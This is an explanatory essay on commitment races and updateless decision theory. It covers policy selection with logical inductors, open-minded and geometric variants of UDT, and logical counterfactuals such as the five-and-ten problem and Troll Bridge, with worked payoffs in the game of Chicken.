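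A prior that includes best-responders can make Press look good even to an agent that expects to crash half the time. Best-responders swerve for a committed opponent, so Press does as well against them as against yielders. If 30 percent of opponents yield, 20 percent are best-responders and 50 percent press, then Press is worth 2.0, Deter 1.85 and Yield 1.6.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes two agents that each want to settle their policy before everyone else. In effect they must choose simultaneously, like players who write their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Other agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on experience of how such encounters usually go. An agent that insists on choosing its policy before consulting any experience can't do this. Each of the two wants to understand how the other will react to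 it, but must investigate even this updatelessly. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

### Why a bounded agent cannot simply pick a wiser prior

An agent with *y* = 0.6 may do better by thinking for longer before it fixes its prior. Suppose it expects another hour's thought to move its estimate to either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. At 0.4 it would yield and expect a payoff of 1.8, and at 0.8 it would press and expect 3.2. The average is 2.5, compared with 2.4 for pressing at once, so the extra hour raises its expected payoff by 0.1.

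The hour of thinking is worth 2.5 if nobody takes advantage of the delay. But thinking about how many opponents press may reveal an opponent's commitment, and an agent that hasn't yet fixed its policy will respond by swerving. If *d* is the chance that the hour ends this way, with a payoff of 1, thinking is worth 2.5 − 1.5*d*. When *d* is greater than one fifteenth, the agent does better by its own estimate to commit now, with *y* still at 0.6.

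The agent's estimate of *d* comes from the same immature beliefs as its estimate of *y*. It can't ask its wiser future self whether the extra hour would be safe without doing some of the thinking it is worried about. It also never reaches a point where it has plainly learned enough, because there is always more to find out, and it can't tell in advance which discoveries would help it or weaken its position. An agent that commits to aggression after thinking about commitment races for three seconds has a poor idea of what it is missing. After a year of thinking it would have a better idea, but it would also have more to understand if its opponents had spent the year thinking too.

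Demski added that agents face a harder decision with less time to think about it. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, and choosing a policy that accounts for how other agents choose theirs is harder still. Meanwhile, each agent wants to finish early and to have a policy simple enough for the others to predict.

### Learning first, as an updateless choice

Defenders object that an updateless agent can choose a policy of learning as much as it can and then responding to what it finds. Careful critics agree, but say the problem lies in the agent's earlier decision about which facts may affect its actions.

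The objection somewhat weakens the example of the two agents that crash, because neither agent considered reading the opponent's program and then doing the opposite of what the opponent will do. If 60 percent of opponents yield regardless and 40 percent press regardless, that policy earns 4 from the first group and 1 from the second, an average of 2.8, compared with 2.4 for Press. An updateless agent that can read its opponents would therefore choose this policy, even if it had the prior that led the others to crash.

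But this result depends on the yielders' yielding whatever the agent does. Suppose a third of them are really best-responders, so that 40 percent of opponents yield, 20 percent are best-responders and 40 percent press. The best-responders swerve for an agent that presses but go straight against one that they expect to give way. The payoffs are now:

| Policy | Yield (40%) | Best-responder (20%) | Press (40%) | Expected payoff |
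|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.40 |
| **Read and respond** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| **Deter** | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.08 |
| **Yield** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

Press is again the best of the four. If 60 percent of opponents would give way to an agent that presses, Press becomes the better choice once best-responders make up more than about 13 percent of all opponents. So an agent that hasn't studied its opponents must guess how many of them would exploit its willingness to learn, and this guess determines whether it learns anything that can affect its behaviour.

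Two agents also get stuck when both plan to read and respond, because each needs the other's answer before it can give its own. They can escape only if at least one has a rule for what to do when no answer arrives, and the agent has to choose that rule by its prior. If both agents have a rule to go straight, they crash.

In the essay, Demski accepts the defenders' general point that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. An agent with poor early beliefs could then protect itself by waiting, provided those beliefs were good enough for it to recognize how poor they were. Demski doubts that agents can rely on this, because the best available theory of logical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short computation. The lack of such a guarantee is a central difficulty in designing an algorithm with a sensible stopping point.

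### Rare priors and safe thoughts

Perhaps few agents would have priors that recommend Press. If one updateless agent in ten had such a prior, and the agents met at random, only one encounter in a hundred would be between two such agents.

Whether pressing stays rare depends on what the other nine do. If they play Yield, an agent with accurate beliefs expects 3.6 from Press and 2.8 from Yield, so the scarcity of pressers gives it a reason to press. If they play Deter, it expects only 2.52 from Press and 2.77 from Deter, so it does better not to press. Relying on pressing to stay rare therefore means relying on agents to have priors that lead them to deter aggression, and updatelessness doesn't supply those priors. An agent may also face this problem early in its development, when its beliefs about other agents are still odd, even if further thought would have corrected them.

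Selection might remove some of the aggressive agents. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule stake only part of their wealth, to maximise its long-run growth, and they tend to outlast gamblers who maximise their expected winnings on each bet. An updateless agent that presses is more like a gambler who maximises expected winnings. If each payoff multiplied an agent's resources, one crash would wipe it out, and an agent with a 60 percent chance of meeting a yielder at each encounter would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving five. An agent that always makes the best response never crashes into a committed opponent, but opponents may exploit it so often that it loses most of its resources. It is therefore unclear which of the two agents would last longer.

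Another hope is that most thinking is safe. People have learned a great deal of mathematics and game theory without obvious loss of bargaining power, and an agent might notice that certain kinds of discovery almost never harm it. Kokotajlo has suggested that a cautious agent could go on reasoning in general but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents may have committed to until it had found a bargaining method with good properties. He thought this might work if agents were clever enough to adopt the precaution before they learned too much about one another.

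This seems the most practical of the replies, because it requires only that harmful thoughts be few and fairly easy to recognise. But it gives up on finding a rule that works for every prior. The agent has to judge which subjects are dangerous before it has explored them, and the boundary is unlikely to be sharp. Even a general study of incentives in Chicken gives the agent information about its opponents, because it suggests that they will have tried to commit early. Agents with different beliefs will draw the boundary in different places, and some will treat so many subjects as dangerous that they commit almost at once.

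### Revising the prior when new possibilities appear

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent revise its prior when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. The agent asks what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, given what it now understands, and then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, which may no longer make sense. For example, it could discover halfway through a board game that the rules forbid its next planned move.

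In the version of Chicken with Normal and Crazy predictors, an open-minded agent acquires the missing value of *e*, the probability that the predictor is Crazy. Suppose it sees the predictor go straight, realises that Crazy predictors are possible, and decides it should have set *e* at 0.8 from the start. Always going straight would then be worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and swerving when the predictor goes straight would be worth 1, so the agent swerves. But a Normal predictor can foresee this and go straight on purpose, to bring Crazy predictors to the agent's attention. The agent then gets 1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 4, because the Normal predictor would have foreseen that it would never swerve.

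The post shows that an agent cannot, in general, both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and it favours following the best policy. Kokotajlo objected that the race would then continue as long as agents could influence what others become aware of, since a bully could threaten an open-minded agent and count on its awareness growing until the agent gave in. A defender of the proposal replied that others could profit only by drawing the agent's attention to possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the beginning. This reply is fair in the example, because an agent that had always known about Crazy predictors and had set *e* at 0.8 would also have swerved.

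It assumes, though, that the agent has a good way of choosing *e* once the possibility occurs to it, and the proposal doesn't specify one. If the agent treated the two types of predictor as equally likely, it would set *e* at one half. Going straight would then be worth 2, so the agent would never swerve and would crash into every Crazy predictor it met. The agent may also later discover better principles for setting priors, and will then have to decide whether to revise its commitments again.

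The post acknowledges that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to close its mind for good. It might do so to save computing power, because it expects to acquire beliefs that it doesn't now endorse, or because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. The last reason can be strong in a commitment race, since a closed-minded agent gets 4 from a Normal predictor that would give an open-minded agent only 1. An agent that has not yet heard of Crazy predictors sees only the advantage of closing its mind, and may do so before it learns of them.

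## Attempts to build a logically updateless agent

To program a logically updateless agent, a designer has to decide when the agent fixes its prior and make sure that its later, better-informed reasoning still serves the policy it chose. Garrabrant thought this second requirement explained why logical updatelessness is hard while empirical updatelessness is easy. An agent that is updateless only about observations can write its policy as a table. In counterfactual mugging, the table has one row for heads and one for tails, and the agent understands both before the toss. Its later selves only have to look up the right row.

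The agent can't list the results of computations in such a table, because listing everything it might work out about an opponent's program would mean doing most of the work in advance. Instead, it has to choose a program to run later, and that program will have far more information than the agent has when choosing it. Garrabrant compared the problem to that of a person directing a more powerful AI system.

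Even Deter involves some delegation of this kind. An early, ignorant agent can understand the rule "against an opponent committed to going straight, go straight with probability 0.3", but only the later reasoner can judge whether ten thousand lines of code amount to a commitment. If it judges too loosely, the agent will crash into opponents that would have swerved, and if it judges too strictly, opponents can pressure the agent without risk. The early agent can't check the judgement because it can't read the code.

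According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, one early design failed because it was updateless about which logical theory describes the agent's world rather than about the results of computations. An agent can be unsure which axioms it will be given and still treat the output of a particular program as settled.

### Prices on mathematical sentences

Most of the later designs start from logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute. Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced them in *Logical Induction* (2016). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains them as a kind of stock market. Each sentence, such as "this program goes straight", is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the probability the inductor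 gives the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one at a time and reveals them to the market.

The traders are computer programs that each bet on some pattern in the prices. An inductor has to set prices so that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If the inductor kept underpricing some recognisable class of true sentences, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them, so the inductor must eventually raise their prices.

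The usual standard for rational belief requires that no bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. A bounded agent can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who has computed more can always find such bets. Logical induction uses a weaker standard, which requires only that such bets be hard to find.

In a commitment race, a logical inductor might assign "the opponent goes straight" a probability of 0.4 on day 100 and 0.99 on day 10,000, long before anyone proves it. An agent that acts on the latest value will swerve once it exceeds one half. The theory guarantees good probabilities only in the long run, and on any early day they can be almost anything.

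### Choosing early and computing late

Policy selection uses the same market at two different stages. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, described it for an agent that will eventually run its inductor to day *n*. A function *f* picks out an earlier day, *f*(*n*). If *n* is one million and *f* is the square root, for example, that is day 1,000. The agent then takes these steps:

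1. It runs the inductor to day *f*(*n*).
2. It takes a list of candidate policies, each of which is a program that reads market prices and returns an act.
3. It uses the prices on day *f*(*n*) to estimate the expected payoff of adopting each candidate.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest estimate.
5. It runs the inductor on to day *n* and gives the new prices to the selected program, which acts on them.

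If E with the subscript *f*(*n*) stands for an expectation at the early prices, and P with the subscript *n* for the late prices themselves, the rule is

π\* = the π that maximises E<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>[*U* | the agent selects π], and the agent's act is π\*(P<sub>*n*</sub>).

The candidates can be quite short because the market does most of the computation. To carry out Deter, a program only has to look up the late price of "the opponent is committed to going straight" and, if that price is high, draw a random number.

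Demski added two precautions. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, so that the market gets evidence about policies the agent wouldn't otherwise try. Without this, an agent that wrongly believed it would suffer for taking $10 instead of $5 would always take the $5 and never discover its mistake. The list of candidate policies must also grow slowly, because an agent that picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one it has overrated, and traders need time to find such errors and bet against them.

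In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, the market on day *f*(*n*) assigns probability 1/2 to the trillionth digit of pi being even, so a program that pays has an expected value of $450 and the agent selects it. By day *n*, the market price for the digit being even is close to 1. The program still pays because its decision doesn't depend on that price.

This works only if the digit is too hard for the early market to predict. If Omega used the tenth digit, the price would be close to 0 or 1 by day 1,000, and an agent that would lose by paying would select a program that refuses. A slower-growing *f* would cover easier digits, but the agent would then choose all its policies with cruder beliefs. Demski thought this trade-off was real, since an agent that is updateless about easy facts has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Policy selection includes no rule for how slowly *f*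 should grow, and for that reason Demski called it "a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems than any other known trick.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asked how much an agent should know about prime numbers before it decides how to respond to a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a certain 100-digit number is composite and pays $10,000 if it is prime. Paying is worthwhile if the probability that the number is prime exceeds about 0.99 percent. About 0.43 percent of 100-digit numbers are prime, so an agent that knows only the length refuses. If it also notices that the number is odd, the probability rises to 0.87 percent, and it still refuses. If it then checks that the number isn't divisible by 3, the probability reaches 1.3 percent and it pays. If it then runs a primality test and finds that the number is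 composite, it refuses again. There is no special reason to use the agent's beliefs at any one of these stages as its prior.

One reader of Demski's 2017 post suggested applying the method to itself, so that a still earlier market decides how the day-1,000 market should choose. Under the square-root rule, that earlier market is from about day 32. But the argument for consulting day 1,000 instead of day one million also favors day 32 over day 1,000, and then day 6 over day 32. The same reader warned that an agent that stops too early may hand control to beings that don't exist, and one that stops too late may miss chances to cooperate.

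### Two players that stop on different days

Suppose two policy-selection agents, Early and Late, play Chicken, each with a full copy of the other's code. Early selects its policy on day 10 and Late selects on day 1,000. By then, Late's market has had time to reproduce Early's ten days of trading, so Late knows which policy Early selected. Early's market cannot reproduce Late's thousand days of trading by day 10.

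If Early expects Late to respond to its policy, Early selects Press, and Late then selects Yield and gets 1. Late never changes its policy after selecting it, but it selects that policy after taking Early's commitment into account, so it behaves just like a best-responder.

Late would have done better to select on day 5, provided Early's market could then follow its choice. Late's beliefs would have been worse, but this may not deter it. Let *b* be the probability that immature prices lead the agent to a policy that earns nothing. Going first is then worth 4(1 − *b*) and going second is worth 1, so going first is better if *b* is below three quarters. An agent could rationally go first even if it expected to earn nothing two times out of three. If both agents reason like this and stop on the same early day, neither can reproduce the other's choice, and they may both select Press and crash.

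An agent may also want to stop early so that weaker opponents can follow its reasoning. Demski discussed a problem in which a predictor with less computing power than the agent puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize in a second box. An agent that simulates the predictor knows what is in the first box before it chooses, and taking both then always seems better. The predictor can foresee this in general terms, so it leaves the first box empty. Policy selection wins the large prize if *f*(*n*) is small enough for the predictor to reproduce the selection and respond to it.

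Policy selection therefore removes any reason to avoid computing after day *f*(*n*), but it rewards an agent for making *f*(*n*) smaller than its opponent's. Demski expected play to change dramatically between agents with different *f*, but did not work out the game theory.

### Why updateless agents may need to learn about each other

By 2019, Demski had come to think that updateless decision theory (UDT) was wrong in spirit, not just in its details. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that UDT provides no tools for coordination between agents, and links this failure to its trouble with logical uncertainty.

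Supporters had hoped that updateless agents would reach cooperation by reasoning about one another. The best-known model is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots do cooperate. But the standard method for calculating what such programs do works in rounds, and treats a statement as provable in a given round if it held in every earlier one. Viewed round by round, FairBot cooperates until the other program defects and then defects for ever, which is the Grim Trigger strategy from repeated games. Demski offered this as an analogy rather than a proof, but it suggests that even cooperation based purely on logic depends on something like a history of play.

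Most explanations of how players arrive at the same equilibrium also depend on repetition, real or imagined. Imagined repetition turns a single encounter into a repeated game, and repeated games have many equilibria. By the folk theorem, almost any average payoffs can be stable if each player gets more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. In Chicken, a driver can always secure 1 by swerving, so two drivers could be stuck at an average of 1.1 each when 3 was possible.

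*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* has the same limitation. It shows that inductors of similar strength that play a game repeatedly approach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, can link the players' choices. The best correlated equilibrium that treats the two Chicken players alike gives them an average of about 2.67 each. They both swerve a third of the time, and each goes straight alone a third of the time. But it is also a correlated equilibrium for one player always to go straight and the other always to swerve, and the result doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Large differences in power complicate matters further, because a strong inductor can simulate a weak one.

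Demski concluded that agents need something like experience of each other to coordinate, which updateless agents deny themselves. The essay explains this using a veil of ignorance, behind which an agent doesn't know which of its possible selves it will turn out to be. An updateless agent can coordinate with those selves because they all share a prior, and so stand behind the same veil. Two separate agents may not share a prior. People often hold similar beliefs because they have spent years learning about the same world, but agents behind a veil set aside what they have learned, so they may have less in common.

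This argument is a reason to doubt that agents from different designers will know they have the same prior. It doesn't affect agents that do know this, as in the earlier case where both choose Deter.

In the comments below the essay, one commenter doubted that opponents could exploit an agent for thinking more, and proposed an agent that searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get at least that much" and takes the act with the best guarantee. Another asked whether a human with far less computing power should swerve when playing Chicken against it. The first commenter eventually agreed that a human who trusted the agent's proofs could go straight and make it swerve. The agent would prove that the human was going straight and treat this as settled, so the human would get 4 and the agent 1.

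Demski suggested that agents might learn to be updateless instead of starting from a fixed prior. If each agent built its veil from an accurate picture of what could happen, their veils would be more likely to match. Demski admitted that it was unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

### Pricing one's own future beliefs

Martín Soto, Abram Demski and Alex Appel returned to the design problem in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a technical report for the September 2023 symposium of the research initiative PIBBSS. They added conditions to logical induction so that it could support a version of updateless decision theory. One of their aims, mentioned in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, was to design an agent that never needs to make commitments because it already does whatever it would have committed to.

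Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) did not succeed in building a logically updateless agent. In *Understanding Trust*, they judged the resulting decision theory "not a very good one" and noted that they had not proved that such an agent would leave itself unmodified. They also described two obstacles that any successor has to overcome.

One problem is size. For an agent that learns by computing, a policy must specify an action for each state of belief, and a state of belief is a long list of prices. To compare policies, the agent needs probabilities for the states it might reach. But a sentence that lists all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the market trades that day. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for assigning probabilities to these long sentences, so that changes in the market's prices can be treated as ordinary updates on evidence. Soto proposed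 another rule, that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, however long they are. For example, an agent that believes every program of a certain type goes straight should expect this even of one too long to appear in any sentence the market has traded.

The other obstacle is the prior. An inductor's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary, so an agent has little reason to honour the commitments it would have made based on them. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some set of conditions like Eisenstat's and Soto's would yield a workable theory, but they haven't shown this.

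They did prove a simple theorem about whether ideal updateless agents have an incentive to commit. Suppose the payoff of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Then anything an agent could gain by modifying itself, it could also gain by behaving the same way without the modification. So an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, and in this sense has no need to bind itself. They extended the result to agents that choose one act at a time, but only by assuming that the agent can judge how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

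In a race between bounded agents, the theorem's main assumption often fails. A driver who throws out the steering wheel behaves the same as a driver whose ten thousand lines of code always lead to going straight. But an opponent with an hour to inspect them can recognise only the first as committed, so the two may get different payoffs. An agent can then gain by modifying itself to make its commitment visible, even if the modification doesn't change what it would do.

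### Choosing what to ignore

The amount of time an agent spends thinking may be the wrong thing to limit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) gives an example in which an updateless agent does better to learn something before it chooses. Omega will pay you $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided you would have paid $1 had it been 0. You may first look at a clue, which matches the hidden bit three times out of four. If you ignore the clue and always agree to pay, you expect

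0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If you look, and agree to pay only when the clue is 1, you expect

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking at the clue helps because Omega leaves it unchanged when working out what you would have done if the hidden bit had been different. If Omega changed the clue as well, you would do better to decide without it. Demski and colleagues make the same point with a coin of unknown bias that Omega tosses a few times while you watch, and they want an agent to treat the results of computations the same way.

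This would be a better rule for Chicken than stopping on a set day. An agent could safely learn the payoffs before selecting its policy, because an opponent predicting the agent treats the payoffs as fixed, but it couldn't safely learn the opponent's commitment, which the opponent chose in response to its prediction of the agent. The rule requires a clear account of what an agent observes when it computes, though, and Demski and colleagues don't yet have one. A single day of trading can change the prices of both a theorem about games and a sentence about the opponent.

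If an agent could list the facts it might learn, it could commit to ignoring any subset of them. With three facts, there are eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. Suppose the facts are whether this opponent presses, how common pressing is in general, and how long the opponent's program has been running. An agent that ignores the first two is more updateless than one that ignores only the first. But an agent that ignores only the first is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second, because each uses a fact the other ignores. Choosing how updateless to be is therefore not a matter of finding the right point on a single scale.

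Real agents have no complete list, so they need a program that filters information as it arrives. A crude filter might reject any sentence containing the words "goes straight". Opponents could easily predict this filter, but they could also evade it with a proof that their program never turns the wheel. A more discerning filter has to analyze information before rejecting it, so opponents may be able to influence it, like any other procedure that studies them before deciding what the agent may use.

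Commitments can also be provisional. An agent might commit to ignoring its opponent's commitment unless the result of a computationally demanding calculation releases it from doing so. An opponent without the computing power to repeat the calculation would not know whether the agent was really committed. Provisional commitments give bounded agents more moderate options than Press, but the agents still gain by choosing an option before their opponents do.

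### New possibilities and old facts

*Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes conceiving of a possibility from learning that it is true. An agent that has always known that opponents might press doesn't revise its prior when it computes that its opponent does, so it sticks to Deter. The agent therefore needn't fear learning what an opponent has done, as long as it had considered the possibility beforehand. If it hadn't, opponents can still exploit it, as in the example of the Crazy predictors.

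The post's appendix discusses a popular rule for such revisions, called reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the relative odds of the old possibilities. An agent that thought yielders were three times as common as best-responders would keep that ratio after assigning some probability to Crazy predictors. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to assign to the new possibility. Critics also object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If people write Crazy programs because opponents tend to give way, discovering such programs is a reason to think yielders are more common. The post leaves logical uncertainty to future work, so it offers a way to repair a prior but not yet a design for a logically updateless agent.

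Demski later argued that an updateless agent must sometimes abandon even possibilities it has always considered. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega asks an agent for $100 every week, each time because of the same coin toss. Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a bargain as the first, so the agent keeps paying forever. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week, and more so if the coin were replaced by a digit of pi.

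A broad prior makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it might be born either on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to update. On Earth, it may then refuse Omega's offer because of the lizards' reward, even though it knows by then that the lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will include many worlds with similar rewards.

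Demski's tentative remedy, eventual learning, is to update the prior slowly. At time *t* the agent uses the beliefs it held, or would have held, at an earlier time *g*(*t*), where *g*(*t*) increases without limit. Every fact eventually enters the prior, so the agent stops paying for the old coin. But *g* is as arbitrary as *f* was, and if *g*(*t*) equals *t*, the agent updates on everything.

Patient opponents can also exploit an agent that eventually learns. Suppose an agent plays the same opponent every week, using Deter until the opponent's commitment enters the agent's prior and yielding from then on. While Deter lasts, an opponent that presses loses 0.2 a week, because it gets 2.8 instead of the 3 it would get by swerving. Once the agent yields, the opponent gets 4, a gain of 1 a week, so it recovers a hundred weeks of losses in twenty. If the opponent expects to play for long enough,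 it will press from the start, and the outcome will depend on who can hold out longer.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) keeps the prior but changes how the agent uses it. In its motivating example, a machine must find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, and begins with even odds. Rainbows are slightly easier to make. If each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in worlds where the other is true, making rainbows everywhere has an expected score of 100 under the prior, while making whatever people turn out to value scores 95. An ordinary updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

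Demski proposed that the hypotheses bargain instead. Their fallback, if they can't agree, is the policy of an agent that updates normally. Let *V*<sub>A</sub>(π) and *V*<sub>B</sub>(π) be the expected payoffs of policy π according to hypotheses A and B, and let π<sub>0</sub> be the fallback. Among policies that leave neither hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the agent chooses the one that maximises

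(*V*<sub>A</sub>(π) − *V*<sub>A</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>)) × (*V*<sub>B</sub>(π) − *V*<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>)).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, applied inside a single agent. It can make the agent less aggressive in Chicken. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, A and B, about its opponents. Under both, every opponent is either a best-responder or a rock, which always goes straight. Best-responders make up 80 percent of opponents under A and 20 percent under B. An agent that updates will swerve for any committed opponent, and best-responders will exploit this, so the fallback is worth 1 under both hypotheses.

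| Policy | Under A | Under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| **Deter** | 2.54 | 1.16 | 1.85 |
| **Fallback** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary updateless agent selects Press, which has the highest average payoff. The bargaining agent rejects Press because it leaves hypothesis B worse off than the fallback would, and selects Deter, which benefits both hypotheses. Two bargaining agents would both swerve and get 3 each, whereas two ordinary updateless agents with the same prior would crash.

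The result depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that this particular opponent is a best-responder and the other is that it is a rock. Under the rock hypothesis, Deter is worth only 0.7, less than the fallback's 1, so the agent falls back on swerving and best-responders exploit it again. Demski noticed the same difficulty with counterfactual mugging in 2024, since the branch in which the agent pays gets nothing in return. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges a related weakness. If the prior contains two hypotheses with exactly opposed interests, the product cannot rise above zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer a policy even if it helps all the other hypotheses. A very broad prior will usually contain such a pair.

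The bargaining agent also has to fix its hypotheses before it studies its opponent. If it waits until its market has identified the opponent as committed, it may have only one hypothesis left, and so no other to bargain with.

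## Whether the remedy needs a theory of logical counterfactuals

To choose a policy, an agent has to score policies it will never adopt. Suppose an agent's code leads it to choose Deter, and its opponent has learned this by running the code. To compare Deter with Press, the agent had to estimate what the opponent would have done if the same code had led to Press. This is a logical counterfactual, because the code can lead only to Deter, and the opponent's reply to this code is also fixed.

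We can't use classical logic to work out what the opponent would do if the code chose Press, because a false statement implies everything. Since the code chooses Deter, "if it chose Press, the opponent would swerve" counts as true, and so does "if it chose Press, the opponent would go straight". Conditional probability also fails if the agent is certain it won't press. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which in this case is zero divided by zero.

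In some games the agent can do without a theory of logical counterfactuals. If the opponent is a program that takes another program's code as its input, the agent can run the opponent on a short program that always goes straight and see how it responds. The agent doesn't have to suppose anything logically impossible, because it is only replacing one player with another. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who write down decision problems do the same thing when they describe a situation with a gap for the agent and then try different agents in the gap. However, the test shows only how the opponent responds to the short program, and the opponent may not recognise the same commitment in the agent's much longer code. If the opponent is acting on a rough impression of the agent that it formed long ago, the agent has no input to replace.

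### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can get even a trivial choice wrong. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant's survey, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5.

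The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the statement has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof and take the $5, as its code requires.
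3. The first half of the statement is then true, since the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a false "if" clause implies anything.
5. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof.

The agent then finds this proof and takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, it never discovers that its belief about the $10 is absurd. Thinking for longer doesn't help. Similarly, a program playing Chicken could press because it has proved that its opponent would go straight if the program played Deter, even though the proof works only because the program never plays Deter.

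Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 in this example, but if its surroundings run on a more complicated program that does the same thing, the shortest proof may be the spurious one. Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do is not enough either. If it almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, it will expect disaster on the right because it would be damaged if it went there.

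The agent could also act at random now and then, as in policy selection. But a random act can have different results from the same act done as a matter of policy. In their example, an interviewer who can read an applicant's code might overlook a single random theft, but would never hire a guard whose policy was to steal. The same problem arises in Chicken when an agent always yields to a best-responder. The best-responder goes straight, so the agent gets 1 each time. If the agent goes straight once at random, it crashes and gets 0, and may conclude that going straight is worth nothing. A settled and visible policy of going straight would have earned it 4.

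### Troll Bridge

One defence against spurious proofs is to prevent an agent from proving that it won't take an action. The "chicken rule", which is unrelated to the game of Chicken, does this by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. As long as the agent's logic is consistent, no such proof can exist.

Sam Eisenstat found a way to turn this defence against the agent, which *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In one version, the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes whichever option has the higher expected payoff, and it wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the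 chicken rule made the agent cross. With consistent logic the rule never comes into play, so the agent could cross in safety. It refuses because of another argument from Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose that it crosses anyway. Crossing can't have looked better than wading, so the chicken rule must have made it cross.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
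4. So a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would make this true, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll counts a random crossing as crossing for a bad reason. An exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. Demski was fairly sure that policy selection fails too, because the early stage at which the agent selects its policy moves later as the agent grows, and the agent will eventually have found the proof by then.

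One reader thought the agent in Troll Bridge was sane to refuse to cross. On this reader's account, the agent would have to prove that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compared the agent to a chess player, who must think a move through without first assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because avoiding it makes it look insane. The reply accepted that Troll Bridge might be too hard and that theorists may have to give up on it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* claims that an agent whose logical reasoning is somewhat loose can escape the proof by luck.

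The difficulty also affects one of the more attractive definitions of a logical counterfactual, a conjecture of Garrabrant's based on the length of proofs. Roughly, a statement B would hold if a false statement A were true, provided B has a much shorter proof from A than not-B has. This works well for the digit of pi. Starting from "the trillionth digit is odd", it takes a few steps to show what a program that branches on the digit would do, whereas proving that the digit is even takes a long calculation. But *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice between two acts. The first yields 5, and the second yields 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. For a certain agent, there is a proof that the second act leads to 0 and no proof that it doesn't. The definition therefore gives 0 as the result of an act that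 would have yielded 10.

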